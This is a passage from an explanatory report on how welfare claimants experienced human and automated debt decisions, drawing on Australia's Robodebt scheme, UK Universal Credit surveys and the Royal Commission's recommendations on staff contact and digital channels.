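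Claimants who reached staff did not always get help. According to the public service union, staff in Centrelink offices often noticed errors they could have corrected quickly, but managers told them to send people back to the website. The department replied that these staff did not necessarily have the right training. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says the short-term employees hired to handle the extra enquiries also lacked the necessary expertise.

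Contact with a person could even make the process feel worse. In an account published by Victoria Legal Aid, a Centrelink officer phoned someone about a debt of more than A$2,300 and asked them to "accept" it without explaining its basis. The recipient felt they had no choice. The officer used the call to get agreement to the debt, not to find out whether it was real.

Some recipients stopped claiming benefits. Taylor, who proved with old payslips that he owed nothing, told The Canberra Times that he would never seek welfare again. The New Daily's *Robodebt victims told borrow to pay* (2022) quotes a lawyer whose client feared losing her job in the pandemic but refused to ask Centrelink for help in case it led to another debt. An agency's accounts would show this as lower spending, even though people in need are going without.

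These accounts come from people who went to lawyers, journalists or a parliamentary inquiry, so they probably overrepresent the worst experiences. Per Capita's *Distress amplification* (2023) draws on a larger group, 877 people who had received notices, and reports that nearly half described much higher stress. But its analysis relied partly on software that scored the emotional tone of their statements, and it calls one result statistically significant even though it missed the usual threshold. It also had no comparison group of people whose debts staff had properly investigated. The study is reasonable evidence that recipients were distressed, but not that the absence of staff caused the distress, since a false debt from a polite official might have upset them nearly as much.

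Some of the problems continued after the scheme ended. In Pursuit's *Without stronger action, Robodebt could happen again*, consumer advocates say the agency still sends vague debt notices, and that people who call about them often face long waits or a recorded message telling them to go online.

### What a sign-off clerk provides

A clerk who approves a debt in two minutes without contacting the claimant learns nothing about the claimant's situation and treats them neither kindly nor rudely. The clerk's name on the letter may make the decision look fairer, as it did to the German public, but it provides almost nothing that the Universal Credit claimants said they valued.

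Four of the six statements that measured efficiency in the 2024 survey were about reaching officials and getting answers from them. Although the clerk is fast, a claimant who is told of a debt within a day and then waits three weeks for a reply would have little reason to rate the agency as efficient.

A reviewer who phones the claimant before deciding can both listen and change the result. The agency could also give claimants someone to contact who does not decide every case, for example through a well-staffed helpline. The Robodebt accounts suggest that this would help only if staff could see how the agency calculated the debt and correct it, or pass it to someone who could.

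Even a good reviewer will find it harder to offer flexibility. If a claimant had more savings than the rules allow, the reviewer cannot ignore that out of sympathy. The reviewer has more discretion over whether an explanation is credible, whether a mistake deserves a penalty and how quickly the person can afford to repay. DWP can also waive a debt, though it rarely does. Claimants who want someone to accommodate their situation may therefore need a person involved in recovering the debt as much as in making the decision.

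Some of what claimants want does not require a person. Only four of the ten statements about individualised treatment mention officials. The others include being able to give one's views before a decision and receiving information specific to one's situation. An online form could collect people's views, if the agency takes account of them, and a well-designed computer-generated letter could provide the information.

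### When claimants prefer speed or distrust staff

Claimants differ on whether they prefer a faster process or a more accurate one. In the 2025 survey, 62% of people whose disability or illness limited them a lot chose the slower, more accurate process, compared with 52% of those without such limits. Among people from ethnic minorities, 51% chose the faster process, compared with 42% of white respondents. Both differences remained after the researchers adjusted for age, gender and education. The researchers did not ask respondents for their reasons, so the greater preference for speed among ethnic minority claimants could reflect urgent need, doubt that a longer process would help them, or something else.

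Ethnic minority respondents were also somewhat more likely than white respondents to choose consistency in Sarah's case (38% compared with 30%), but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for other characteristics. Age made a clearer difference, with 44% of people under 30 choosing consistency compared with about 20% of those aged 50 or over.

Some claimants have good reason to be wary of staff. Claimants interviewed by the Administrative Fairness Lab described officials who were dismissive on the phone, wrote blunt messages or contradicted one another. In Australia, the Commonwealth Ombudsman has linked stigma against welfare recipients to unlawful suspensions of their payments, according to The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026). The government responded with A$44 million, largely for "human decision-makers"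 who will consider people's circumstances before payments stop over a missed appointment or similar requirement. Adding staff will not by itself remove the stigma, because the new decision-makers could share it.

Other claimants like digital contact because they don't have to wait in a phone queue. One told the Lab that a message in the online journal would get a reply by the next day. Young (2025) found that the journal suited some military veterans on Universal Credit, but that online contact could make it harder for those with complex needs to trust DWP. A claimant quoted by Big Issue could not open DWP's digital letters and had to phone instead.

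The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended letting people deal with the agency online, by phone or in person, with more face-to-face help for those who are vulnerable. It also suggested a standing group to tell the government about claimants' experiences, which would reduce its reliance on guesses by people who have never claimed. However, someone who would rather upload payslips online than visit an office may still want a person to read them and decide the case.
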